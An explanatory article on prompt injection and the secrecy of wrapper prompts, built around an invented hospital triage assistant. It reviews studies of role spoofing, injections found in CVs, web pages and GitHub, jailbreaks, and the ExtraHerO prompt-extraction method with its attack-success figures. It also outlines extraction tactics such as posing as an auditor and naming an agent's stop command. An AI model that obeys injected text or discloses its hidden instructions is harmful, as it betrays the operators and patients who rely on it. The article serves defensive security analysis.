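# Hiding wrapper prompts and sanitising untrusted input in high-stakes language-model systems

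## What a wrapper prompt is and why outside text can override it

A large language model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. Organisations usually deploy the model inside an application that adds the developer's own text around each piece of incoming text. This added text is the *wrapper prompt*. It can include a statement of the task, rules, the required answer format, templates, worked examples and descriptions of the tools the model can call. Its best-known part is the *system prompt*, which the application sends first, in a role that the model's maker has trained the model to prioritise. *Untrusted input* is everything an outsider can influence, including user messages, documents, emails, web pages and the results of tool calls.

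Operators of systems that help decide who sees a doctor or gets a loan are often advised to keep the wrapper prompt secret and to clean untrusted input before the model reads it. Both precautions exist because current models cannot reliably tell the developer's text from an outsider's, so a model can treat a sentence in a letter as if it were part of the wrapper prompt.

Security practitioners used to speak mainly of the system prompt, but the wider notion is becoming more common. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, lists the ten main risks to language-model applications. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page for programmers, the 2026 edition renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure", so the entry now covers any context that users are not meant to see but an attacker can read back.

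### The hospital assistant

A hospital's assistant might read 10,000 referral letters a day, all from outside the hospital. It scores each letter for urgency using rules in its wrapper prompt, and it can book appointments.

The hospital is invented, but similar wrappers exist in medical research. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reproduces its prompt in an appendix. The system prompt contains the rules: label by the most severe signal, choose the more severe label when uncertain, lower the threshold for vulnerable patients, and do not diagnose. A template fixes the fields of the answer, starting with one of four labels that run from self-care to emergency referral. Worked examples follow, including a mild runny nose (self-care) and a surgical wound that is getting redder (urgent review by a clinician). *Medical Triage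 as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) uses a system prompt with six levels of urgency instead. The hospital's wrapper would look much like these, with a description of the booking tool added.

### One sequence of tokens

When a letter arrives, the application assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the urgency rules and the tool descriptions. It then adds a template, a message such as "score the following letter" with a slot for the letter's text. If the assistant retrieves a clinical guideline or looks up the patient's earlier appointments, the application adds those results too. A *chat template*, which is a set of formatting rules, joins the pieces, and a tokenizer splits the result into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. The model receives only that list of numbers.

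Call the list x₁, x₂, … xₙ. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability

P(next token | x₁, x₂, … xₙ),

picks one, appends it to the list and repeats. A booking is simply a run of such tokens that the application recognises and carries out. The wrapper may occupy x₁ to x₉₀₀ and the letter x₉₀₁ to x₁₅₀₀, but both sit on the same side of the bar, and no step of the calculation sets some of them aside as orders and the rest as material.

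The chat template records who supplied each part of the text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) that modern templates mark the boundaries of messages with *special tokens*, reserved vocabulary entries that only the template can insert. An ordinary word after the opening marker names the role (system, user, assistant or tool). If an outsider types the characters of a marker into a letter, the tokenizer turns them into several ordinary tokens, never the reserved one, so outsiders cannot forge the record of message boundaries. To identify the role of a piece of text, a model only has to go back to the latest special token and read the role word after it. Edelman and colleagues note that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, could do this with two layers.

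However, the guarantee covers only the tokenizer, and nothing forces the model to use the rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes role markers as structural delimiters that the model *learns* to parse, and what a model learns depends on its training conversations. In those conversations, users write short requests, tools return text that looks like data, and the role label nearly always matches the style. A model can therefore identify the role correctly almost every time by guessing from the style, or by looking for anything that resembles a marker. Training exposes these shortcuts only if it includes text deliberately written so that the style and label disagree.

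Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role labels affect the way models represent the role of a piece of text. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on those activations. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening that included a model's written reasoning. The labels had almost no effect on how the reasoning passages registered. Their average probability of being reasoning was 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as *user* text. In that last case, their average probability of being user text was only 2%. This case study used one fairly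 small open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. Attack success also varied with how the hostile text registered. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out confidential data, the success rate rose from 2% when the hostile text registered least strongly as a trusted role to 70% when it registered most strongly.

Edelman and colleagues measured behaviour rather than activations, and tested larger commercial models. They compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the real user requested it with how often it did so when the request was in a tool result, disguised as a user's message. In the office tasks of AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, the compliance rate for disguised requests was between 63% and 104% of the rate for user requests across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of the user's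 requests and 29.7% of the disguised ones, so the true source made no practical difference. The attacker could put any characters into the tool result, so an application that cleans its tool results might do better. But model makers' usual remedy, training models to rank instructions by source, depends on the model identifying the source correctly.

The hospital may not have even this much protection. If the application inserts the letter into the template, the developer's request and the sender's text reach the model in one message under one label, with no boundary between them.

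### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have already solved a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the hospital's staff can look up a patient by surname, and the programmer builds each query by pasting the surname between two single quotation marks. The database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the closing quotation mark and tries to run the rest of the name as part of the command. Someone who deliberately types a quotation mark followed by SQL may be able to read or alter the whole database.

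The solution is the *prepared statement*, also known as a parameterised query. The program first sends the query with a blank where the surname belongs, and the database parses it and fixes what it will do. The program then sends the surname, which the database can only compare with the surnames on file. No characters in the surname can change the query, so nobody has to recognise attacks or keep a list of forbidden phrases.

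A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data. A language model doesn't make this distinction. It has no parser that finishes its work before the data arrives, and it only predicts the next token. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this argument to security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025, after noticing that many colleagues with a background in web security treated the two problems as the same and expected a similar fix. Detecting attacks, marking the data as data and training models to prefer real instructions all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) adds that surveys of classical web security generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries, so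 they miss what happens when a model interprets untrusted prose.

David C prefers an older comparison, the *confused deputy*, which is a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Developers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but a model, on this view, is an "inherently confusable deputy", and its operators can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

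This is a judgement about current models, not a theorem. Edelman and colleagues list several possible architectural changes, such as adding a role signal to every token or feeding each role to the model as a separate stream. The designers report better resistance to injection but have not tested these designs against forged markers. Until such a design is shown to work, the hospital has no equivalent of the prepared statement.

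### Four kinds of attack

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model do something other than the task its developer set. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. For example, someone types a request for a limerick into a translation app and gets a limerick instead of a translation. In the indirect form, the text arrives inside material the model has to process for its task. David C gives the example of a job candidate who, without ever using the recruiter's system directly, hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's model to approve it. Referral letters can carry hidden instructions in the same way, and Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that instructions could reach a clinical documentation system inside imported notes.

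A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to produce content its maker trained it to refuse. For example, a user who cannot get a model to swear might ask it to write a scene in which two pirates swear. A jailbreak gets around the maker's refusals, whereas injection displaces the developer's task, though one message can do both. Goh and colleagues point out that in health care, fictional framing may lead a model to give unsafe medical advice.

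*Prompt extraction* means recovering a hidden wrapper prompt, or its substance, by querying the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts the best-known case, in which Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its instructions with one typed request. People often confuse extraction with injection because an attack can involve both, as Liu's did when he used a direct injection to extract the prompt.

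### Three adversaries, two measures

The hospital has to guard against people with different aims. A sender, such as a relative, a clinic or perhaps a doctor who honestly thinks the patient deserves it, may want a patient seen sooner. This sender needs only a higher score, and one more urgent case among 10,000 letters will not stand out. A thief may want the assistant to retrieve other patients' records and put them somewhere the thief can read, such as the text of an appointment notice. A vandal gains nothing in particular and just wants to make the scores meaningless or fill the clinics with bogus bookings.

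Keeping the wrapper secret is meant to stop all of them from fitting their text to it. A sender who knows that the rules call for the more severe label in doubtful cases can create the right kind of doubt. A thief who knows what the tools are called can refer to them by name. Attackers do use such knowledge when they can get it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, code contributions and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks. In about one in five, the attacker had read the project's workflow and named the target agent's real tools or output fields.

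*Sanitising* means removing or neutralising the hostile parts of untrusted input. It is meant to stop injections and jailbreaks before they reach the model, however much the sender knows about the wrapper, and operators often pair it with a filter that holds back suspicious letters. Goh and colleagues recommend sanitising for health systems and advise keeping passwords and patient data out of system prompts. Neither secrecy nor sanitising limits what the assistant can do once an attack gets through. That requires permission checks outside the model.

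### Attacks outside the laboratory

Job applicants are the nearest real counterpart to the impatient sender. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment firm hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them, as reported in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. At that rate the hospital would receive some 100 such letters a day, though nobody knows whether referrers behave like applicants. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. Zhang and colleagues count these as injections, but under the definition above most are borderline, because a model that scores a false list of skills is still doing its task, on bad evidence.

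Injections like the vandal's also appear on real websites. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added material from two services that scan the internet, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. The most common wording asks the model to return random numbers. Many of the others are defensive, including roughly 4,000 that try to protect a site's content from AI systems and another 3,000 that try to identify bots. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put an injection into malicious code to interfere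 with AI tools that inspect it.

Most of these attempts seem to fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, and compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Recorded incidents are also few. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's 2026 list, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that injection would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successes reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent injection, which may be right, but a public count cannot confirm it.

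A less flattering explanation is that current attacks are crude. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they identified, and most targeted any machine that read the page. Someone who writes to one hospital about one patient can put more effort into the attack. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Injections succeeded in 94.4% of trials, including scenarios in which the model recommended thalidomide and other drugs contraindicated in pregnancy.

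## Deciding what to keep secret and what secrecy is worth

Operators usually keep wrapper prompts secret for security. For example, someone trying to manipulate a hospital's system through a referral letter could write a more effective letter if they had the prompt. Operators also hide prompts to keep decisions fair and to protect work they have paid for. Secrecy serves some of these purposes much better than others.

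The main security reason for hiding the wrapper is that it makes attacks harder to rehearse. Many applications run on commercial models that anyone can rent. An attacker who has the wrapper can load it into a rented copy of the same model, attach a hostile letter and read the score. If the letter fails, the attacker can revise and retest it, perhaps a thousand times, without the hospital seeing any of the attempts. Without the wrapper, the attacker has to send the hospital a real letter about a named patient for every attempt, which takes time and may attract notice. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says the attacker's ultimate goal is to use the recovered prompt in this way, as a transparent stand-in for the real one.

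Fairness is a separate reason for secrecy, because people can exploit a decision rule they know without injecting anything. A relative who knows that spreading redness around a surgical wound moves a letter up the queue can simply mention redness. A filter for injected instructions won't catch this, because the letter contains none. But honest referrers need the rules too. A doctor who doesn't know which symptoms count may leave one out, and the patient waits longer. Health services publish many of their criteria for this reason. In England, for example, public guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence lists the symptoms that justify an urgent referral for suspected cancer. The fairness argument for secrecy is stronger for a bank's fraud score, since honest customers have little use for the threshold.

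The commercial reason for keeping a system prompt secret applies to whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues call system prompts a key form of intellectual property and warn that a thief could replicate a service's functions at almost no cost. That is a risk to the company that sold the hospital its assistant, not to the hospital, which has no competitor to fear. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats the two motives separately, which is sensible because a vendor can easily present one as the other. Park and Park (2026) point out in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* that vendors have every incentive to defend commercial secrecy as a security measure, and that AI companies have begun to use similar arguments. A hospital that is refused access to the prompt for security reasons should ask the vendor whose security the secrecy protects.

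### A key and a design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, set down a principle that security engineers still use. A cipher system should not depend on secrecy, and it should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later put this more bluntly, in a line quoted in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025): "The enemy knows the system being used." Designers who follow the principle keep only one small item secret, the *key*. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of RSA, a widely used encryption method. Its inventors published the method for anyone to attack, and the private key is often the only real obstacle to an eavesdropper.

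A good key is random, so the system's behaviour gives no clue to it, and a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. A key of 128 binary digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and someone guessing one at a time will have to try about half of them on average. If the key leaks, its owner generates another and the stolen one becomes useless.

Unlike a good password, a decision rule can be easy to discover and hard to replace. Suppose a hospital's wrapper prompt raises the urgency of any letter that reports a temperature at or above some threshold, and the threshold could be any of the 60 tenths of a degree from 36.1 to 42.0. Someone who can send otherwise identical letters and learn the result of each can start in the middle and halve the range every time. Since 2⁶ is 64, six letters are enough if the model applies the rule consistently. It won't be perfectly consistent, so the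 real number may be a few dozen. If the threshold leaks, the hospital can't swap it for a random new one, because it has to stay roughly where it is for medical reasons and a random value would harm patients.

A wrapper prompt is therefore mostly part of the system's design. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), since broadened and renamed, says that developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It adds that even if the exact wording never leaks, attackers will almost certainly work out many of the restrictions by using the application and observing its responses. When a leak causes harm, OWASP attributes it to what the developer stored in the prompt or relied on it to enforce.

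One of OWASP's examples shows why the second kind of mistake matters more. A bank chatbot's system prompt states that customers can transfer $5,000 a day and borrow $10,000 in total. OWASP warns that attackers who learn this could get round the limits, which is possible only if the model enforces them. If the bank's payment server rejects any transfer above $5,000, a customer who extracts that limit still can't exceed it, so the bank could publish it.

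This position is in some tension with the same entry's statement that internal decision-making should stay confidential. For passwords, the developer can satisfy both by taking the password out of the prompt. The hospital can't do that with its triage rules, because the model needs them to score the letters. The rules have to stay in a text that OWASP says not to treat as secret, so the hospital has to plan for people discovering them.

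### Sorting the hospital's prompt

Credentials are the one part of the hospital's system that works like Kerckhoffs's key, and they should never be in a prompt. The booking tool needs a password or an access key for the hospital's calendar, and a hurried developer might put it in the tool description. Anyone who extracted the prompt could then log in to the calendar directly, without going through the model. The credential belongs in the ordinary program that carries out bookings. The model only has to produce a request such as "book Tuesday at ten", and the program adds the password when it contacts the calendar. Questioning the model then can't reveal the password, because it was never among the model's tokens. OWASP gives the same advice about database names, user roles and permission structures.

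The prompt has to contain the decision rules and thresholds. The hospital loses little by withholding their exact wording, and doing so may slow down an occasional cheat. But a clinic that refers forty patients a month and sees when each gets an appointment will learn the rules without trying. The hospital can test its rules by imagining that every clinic has a copy. If the scores would then become worthless, the rules rely too much on claims that a sender can invent, and the hospital should check those claims against its own evidence, such as blood results. The law may also limit secrecy. In the European Union, people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

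Filter criteria, the descriptions of what the system should reject or flag, are better candidates for secrecy. An attacker who has them knows which phrases to avoid, and honest referrers don't need them. How long they stay useful depends on how the filter responds to a match. Swire compares two defences of a house, a pit covered with leaves and a hidden camera. When someone falls into the pit, everyone watching learns where it is, whereas a burglar can walk past the camera several times without learning anything. A filter that answers with a refusal is like the pit, while one that quietly passes the letter to a member of staff is closer to the camera, provided the delay doesn't give it away. Swire adds that a defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks. The hospital can likewise change its filter criteria, because they have no medical meaning, but it can't do the same with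 its fever threshold. It can also keep the criteria in a separate program, where extracting the wrapper won't reveal them.

Most of the remaining text sets the polite tone, the answer format and the names of the four urgency labels, and the hospital loses nothing if a stranger reads it. Identifying this text in advance still helps, because an operator who treats the whole prompt as equally sensitive can't tell a serious leak from a trivial one.

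### What the ExtraHerO experiment measured

In November 2026, Li and colleagues offered a way to measure how much an attacker gains from the rest of a prompt once the credentials have been removed. Their paper is mainly about ExtraHerO, an automated method of prompt extraction, but they also tested how an extracted prompt affects a later attack.

They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest were personas of about 100 tokens. The most complex were commercial prompts, some around 4,000 tokens long, taken partly from public collections of leaked prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, served as the chatbot. The attacker could send messages and read the final answers but could not see the model's internals or hidden reasoning.

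ExtraHerO starts from a blank outline of a typical system prompt, with places for the role, the task, the input format, the workflow, the output format, the tools and the constraints. It fills in the outline part by part. One model writes a query, and another compares the chatbot's answer with the draft to identify what is missing, which guides the next query. A third model stops the process when the draft no longer gains new words. If the draft keeps growing while the identified gaps hardly change, it restarts the process, because the chatbot is probably making things up.

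The researchers judged the results in three ways. *Fidelity* is how similar the extracted prompt is to the original. Word overlap can be a misleading measure of this. In one of their examples, a sentence forbidding an agent to open the user's calendar scores as a close match for a sentence telling it to do so. They therefore also counted structural keywords, such as the names of roles and tools, specialist terms and constraints. ExtraHerO recovered 31% of these on average, compared with 20% for the best older method. *Functionality* is how closely a chatbot running on the extracted prompt behaves like the original, and ExtraHerO led on this too.

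*Adversarial utility* is the measure that matters for the value of secrecy. If θ′ is the extracted prompt and ASR is the attack success rate of a later injection, then

adversarial utility(θ′) = ASR with θ′ − ASR without any extracted prompt.

The later injection was meant to make the chatbot print a fixed, harmless sentence. It succeeded 13.33% of the time (20 of 150 prompts) without an extracted prompt and 76.67% of the time (115 of 150) with ExtraHerO's version. The difference, 63.34 percentage points, is the adversarial utility. The paper's abstract reports a 6.0% improvement in adversarial utility on chatbots, which matches ExtraHerO's lead over the next-best extraction method rather than the gain from having an extracted prompt.

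Li and colleagues repeated the test with prompts recovered by five older methods. One is a direct request for the instructions. Another, RememberTheStart, gets the model to continue from a supposed opening of its prompt. The other three (output2prompt, PRSA and T-GPS) reconstruct the prompt from the chatbot's descriptions of itself.

| Extraction method | Structural keywords recovered | Success of later injection | Adversarial utility (points) |
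|---|---|---|---|
| No extraction | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.34 |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.34 |
| Direct request | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.67 |
| RememberTheStart | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.34 |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.34 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.34 |

The results in the top rows look suspicious. Output2prompt recovered only one structural keyword in 300, yet its text tripled the injection's success rate. (The paper's prose puts the gain for the worst older method at 6.67%, which doesn't match its table.) In one example, the direct request produced no prompt, just an offer to help with stock queries, but injections that used the output of direct requests still succeeded 54% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that an injection needs only the most important constraints and can work despite errors in the rest, but that is hard to believe when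 output2prompt recovered so few keywords.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers changed two things at once. The injection without an extracted prompt was a blunt command of a kind that model makers train against, while the injection with one used a milder pretext followed by the extracted text. Some of the improvement may come from the new wording, or from the presence of any prompt-like passage on roughly the right subject. The experiment lacks a control that combines the new wording with an unrelated prompt. If output2prompt's text is a fair substitute for that control, the benefit of a good extraction is 76.67 − 40.67 = 36 points, a little over half the headline figure. The substitute is imperfect because output2prompt's text often captured the general topic.

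The test on agents shows more clearly what an attacker gains from an extracted prompt. Li and colleagues used text on a web page to attack six agents that operate phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Both versions of the attack tried to make the agent abandon its task, in nearly the same words, but the informed version named the agent's own command for stopping, taken from the extracted prompt. ExtraHerO's prompts helped considerably, with an average advantage of 30.5% over the older methods, though they helped less on an agent called Browser Use. One correct command name can be more useful to an attacker than pages of recovered wording.

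The hospital differs from these test systems in ways that could help or hurt it. In a preliminary experiment, extraction became less accurate as prompts grew longer and as the application hid more of the model's output. A referrer who sees only an appointment date gets little information about the prompt. But raising an urgency score by one level is a much subtler goal than making a chatbot print an odd sentence, and success rates at the hospital may be higher or lower than in the tests.

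### When only some attackers have the prompt

Secrecy rarely holds against everyone or fails against everyone. Suppose a share *q* of attackers have the prompt and the rest do not. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the ExtraHerO figures give an average success rate of

q × 76.67% + (1 − q) × 13.33%.

When half the attackers have the prompt, q is 0.5 and the average success rate is 45%. The average rises by 6.3 points for each further tenth of attackers who obtain it. On these figures, keeping the prompt from half of them makes the average almost 32 points lower than publishing it would. If the true rate for uninformed attackers is nearer 41%, for the reason given above, the average at q = 0.5 is about 59% and the reduction is only 18 points. That is still worth having, but more than half of attacks would succeed.

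The formula also assumes that each attacker makes only one attempt. An attacker with a 13.33% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in *n* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − 0.1333)ⁿ. For ten attempts this is 76%, the same as for a single attempt by an attacker who knows the prompt. Real attempts are not independent, and if an attack always works on the same 20 chatbots and never on the other 130, repeating it gains nothing. But where success depends partly on chance, not knowing the prompt mostly means that an attacker has to send more letters.

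*q* can also change quickly. One successful extraction posted on a public forum can raise it from nearly zero to nearly one in an afternoon, so an operator who depends on a low *q* has to notice when that happens.

### Who looks for weaknesses in a hidden system

The discussion so far has assumed that only attackers examine the wrapper. Supporters of openness object that secrecy also keeps away people who would report a weakness. Security specialists have believed for decades, mostly from experience, that this effect is larger than the effect of keeping attackers away. In October 2026, Park and Park set out to derive that conclusion from a mathematical model.

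The players are people who search for weaknesses. Good searchers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, and bad searchers exploit it or sell it. Each player chooses one system to examine, or none, and the first to find a weakness "wins" that system. Examining an open system costs nothing. Examining a closed one costs an amount *k*, since the searcher has to work out how it functions and may risk a lawsuit. If several people examine the same system, player *i* wins with probability

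w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ)],

where *s* is a player's skill and *w* is a weight that rises with skill. Good and bad searchers are equally skilled on average. They differ in their rewards, because selling or exploiting a serious flaw generally pays far more than reporting it.

That difference is enough to produce the result. In the simplest version, with two players and two systems, a player whose reward for winning is V chooses the closed system when

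V × (chance of winning the closed system − chance of winning the open one) > k.

Suppose examining the closed system costs 2, and winning is worth 10 to a bad searcher and 3 to a good one. The bad searcher will examine it if doing so raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, while the good searcher needs a rise of more than 67. If less competition at the closed system raises the chance by 40 points, the bad searcher goes there and the good searcher stays with the open system. The entry cost drives away the searchers the owner wants to attract, which economists call adverse selection.

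Park and Park prove that if someone wins the closed system in this small game, that person is more likely to be bad than the winner of the open system, as long as the bad searcher's reward is at least twice *k*. They then extend the model to many searchers and systems. With enough searchers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to fall to a bad searcher first, even allowing for the chance that nobody examines it. This stronger result also requires bad searchers to be more common among the people with the very highest expected rewards.

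Park and Park calculate upper bounds on how many searchers are enough for one open and one closed system, where a fifth of the searchers are bad. The bounds are between 6 and 63 when good searchers' average reward is no more than three-quarters of bad searchers'. The bound reaches 4,303 in their least favourable case, where the rewards are almost equal, skill matters a great deal and the closed system takes a lot of resources to examine. These bounds are cautious, and the true numbers may be much lower.

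A popular chatbot could easily attract dozens of searchers, but one hospital's triage prompt may not. Few independent researchers would study the prompt even if the hospital posted it online, while impatient senders have a reason to try to exploit it either way. With very few searchers, secrecy may work because nobody examines the hidden system. Park and Park's model also leaves out what happens after a discovery, apart from assuming that good searchers get flaws fixed. That assumption suits ordinary software, where a patch can remove a flaw permanently. A report that the hospital's language model obeys hidden text is useful, but no patch will end the problem. Park and Park also acknowledge that if examining an open system costs every searcher even a small amount, their proof may no longer hold for very large numbers of searchers, though they expect the result to hold in practice.

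The hospital can still use the reasoning without publishing anything. In the model, "openness" includes promising not to sue honest researchers and paying them for reports, as well as documentation. Giving the wrapper to hired testers would make searching easier for good searchers without making it easier for bad ones. The model doesn't include this arrangement, since it assumes searching is equally hard for everyone, but adverse selection would then favour the hospital.

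### Obscurity as one layer

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, concluded in 2002 that secrecy would, in an ideal world, hinder attack and defence equally. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* explains this using the theory of how software becomes more reliable with testing. After a long period of testing and repair, the chance that the next test exposes a failure is roughly K/t, where *t* is the time spent testing and K reflects the quality of the original code. If hiding the design makes every flaw λ times harder for an attacker to find, the attacker's chance falls to K/(λt). But if the friendly testers also worked without seeing the design, they did only t/λ worth of effective testing, and the attacker's chance is K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again.

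The proof assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random and that the owner fixes them at once. Anderson wanted to direct attention to cases where these assumptions fail, and the hospital is one. Its own testers can read the wrapper and outsiders can't, so the factors don't cancel and the hospital keeps the full benefit of λ. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. It is probably lower for a wrapper prompt, because strangers can question the system that contains it.

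Anderson's history of bank security modules shows what can go wrong with this approach. These devices protect the PINs of cash machines, and for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry paid attention to their obscure design. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and many more soon followed. Anderson judged that the attacks had made the technology largely ineffective. The flaws were related, so finding one helped people find the others. Applications built on the same language model are likely to share weaknesses too, and a few years without attacks on a hidden wrapper are weak evidence that it would withstand someone who examined it.

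Hall and colleagues argue for transparency but accept that secrecy can help. A system may well be harder to break if its developer builds in the best available protections and then doesn't describe them. Hall and colleagues object to secrecy as the *main* protection, because it encourages false confidence and, in the long run, careless design. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared real attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure, and found that full disclosure accelerated their spread. However, that study concerned known flaws, which are more immediately useful to an attacker than a description of how a system works.

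Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) gives the most helpful account for deciding when the extra layer is worth having. He asks whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they learn. He uses these questions to reconcile the programmers' slogan "no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". An army may get only one chance to storm a base, whereas a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from home. *Security by Obscurity*, a Princeton CITP blog post on the paper, summarises the rule that secrecy helps little when probing takes little effort, and makes more sense when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless".

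Under this test, the hospital's secrecy works quite well against the anxious relative, who writes once, about one patient, and never sees the score. It does little against a clinic that refers patients every week and can compare its letters with the appointments they produce. It would help least if the hospital added a public chat window that used the same wrapper, because anyone could then experiment for free as often as they liked. The hospital could slow the guessing by limiting how many letters one sender can submit, and make each guess less informative by showing referrers an appointment date instead of a numerical score.

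### Developers who publish their prompts

Some companies publish their system prompts voluntarily. Anthropic has published those of its Claude web and mobile apps since August 2024, with dated versions in its release notes, and presents this as transparency. The versions it published in 2025 left out the tool descriptions, so readers could not see the whole wrapper.

Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub in May 2025, after someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X. Grok had started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said the public would be able to review and comment on every change to the prompt, and that it hoped to strengthen trust in Grok.

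These companies gave up less by disclosing their prompts than a hospital would. Millions of strangers use their chatbots, some of whom extract prompts as a hobby, and Li and colleagues could draw on three public collections of extracted prompts. A consumer chatbot's prompt also consists largely of guidance on tone and conduct, so reading it wouldn't help anyone get ahead of others in a queue, as reading a triage prompt might. But the argument from trust applies more strongly to the hospital, because patients don't choose the triage system and may never know that it exists. Hall and colleagues point out that people often can't opt out of automated decisions about them, and that most will never be able to inspect the technology themselves, so they depend on others being able to examine it.

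The hospital could publish its clinical rules for doctors and patients to criticise, and keep the filter criteria and the exact wrapper text secret. An attacker would then have to practise attacks on an approximation. The ExtraHerO results suggest this would be a modest obstacle, since rough reconstructions were associated with injection success rates of 41% to 71%.

Publishing a prompt does not prevent mistakes either. In July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages on X, and the company deleted the line. Because the prompt was on GitHub, outsiders could see which sentence had changed and when.

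## How well hidden prompts stay hidden

Published figures on how often hidden prompts can be extracted vary widely. In one large test only 4% of attempts succeeded, while in another extraction succeeded against every model tested. Much of the difference comes from whether researchers counted attempts or models, and whether they required the exact text or accepted a rough resemblance.

### Repetition and inference

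The most direct way to extract a prompt is to get the model to repeat it. The wrapper is part of the model's input, so the model can copy it just as it can quote the user's last message. Only training and the developer's instructions discourage this. Attackers usually ask indirectly, for instance by requesting a translation of the instructions, posing as an auditor or working up to the request over several harmless messages. The model may then describe its instructions instead of reciting them, which still reveals their content.

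An attacker can also infer the instructions from the system's behaviour, without ever mentioning them. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which an ordinary user of a web service sends many queries, collects the outputs and tries to recover the system prompt from them. Training a model to refuse questions about its prompt doesn't prevent this, because the service still has to answer ordinary questions.

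Inferring a prompt from its outputs is a poor way to recover the exact words. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, point out that different prompts can produce similar responses. "Treat a fever of 39 or more as urgent" and "mark any patient whose temperature reaches 39 as urgent" would give nearly the same scores, so an attacker could read thousands of scores without learning which sentence the hospital used, though most attackers wouldn't care about the exact wording.

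Outputs can also carry information that a human reader would miss. In an experiment in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), a model had a hidden instruction saying that it loved either owls or trains, and it produced sequences of numbers with no visible trace of either. The author gave these to the base model, the version that exists before training turns it into an assistant, and compared how probable it found each sequence under the two descriptions. For 30 sequences y₁ to y₃₀, the score is the sum of

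log [P(yᵢ | owls) / P(yᵢ | trains)].

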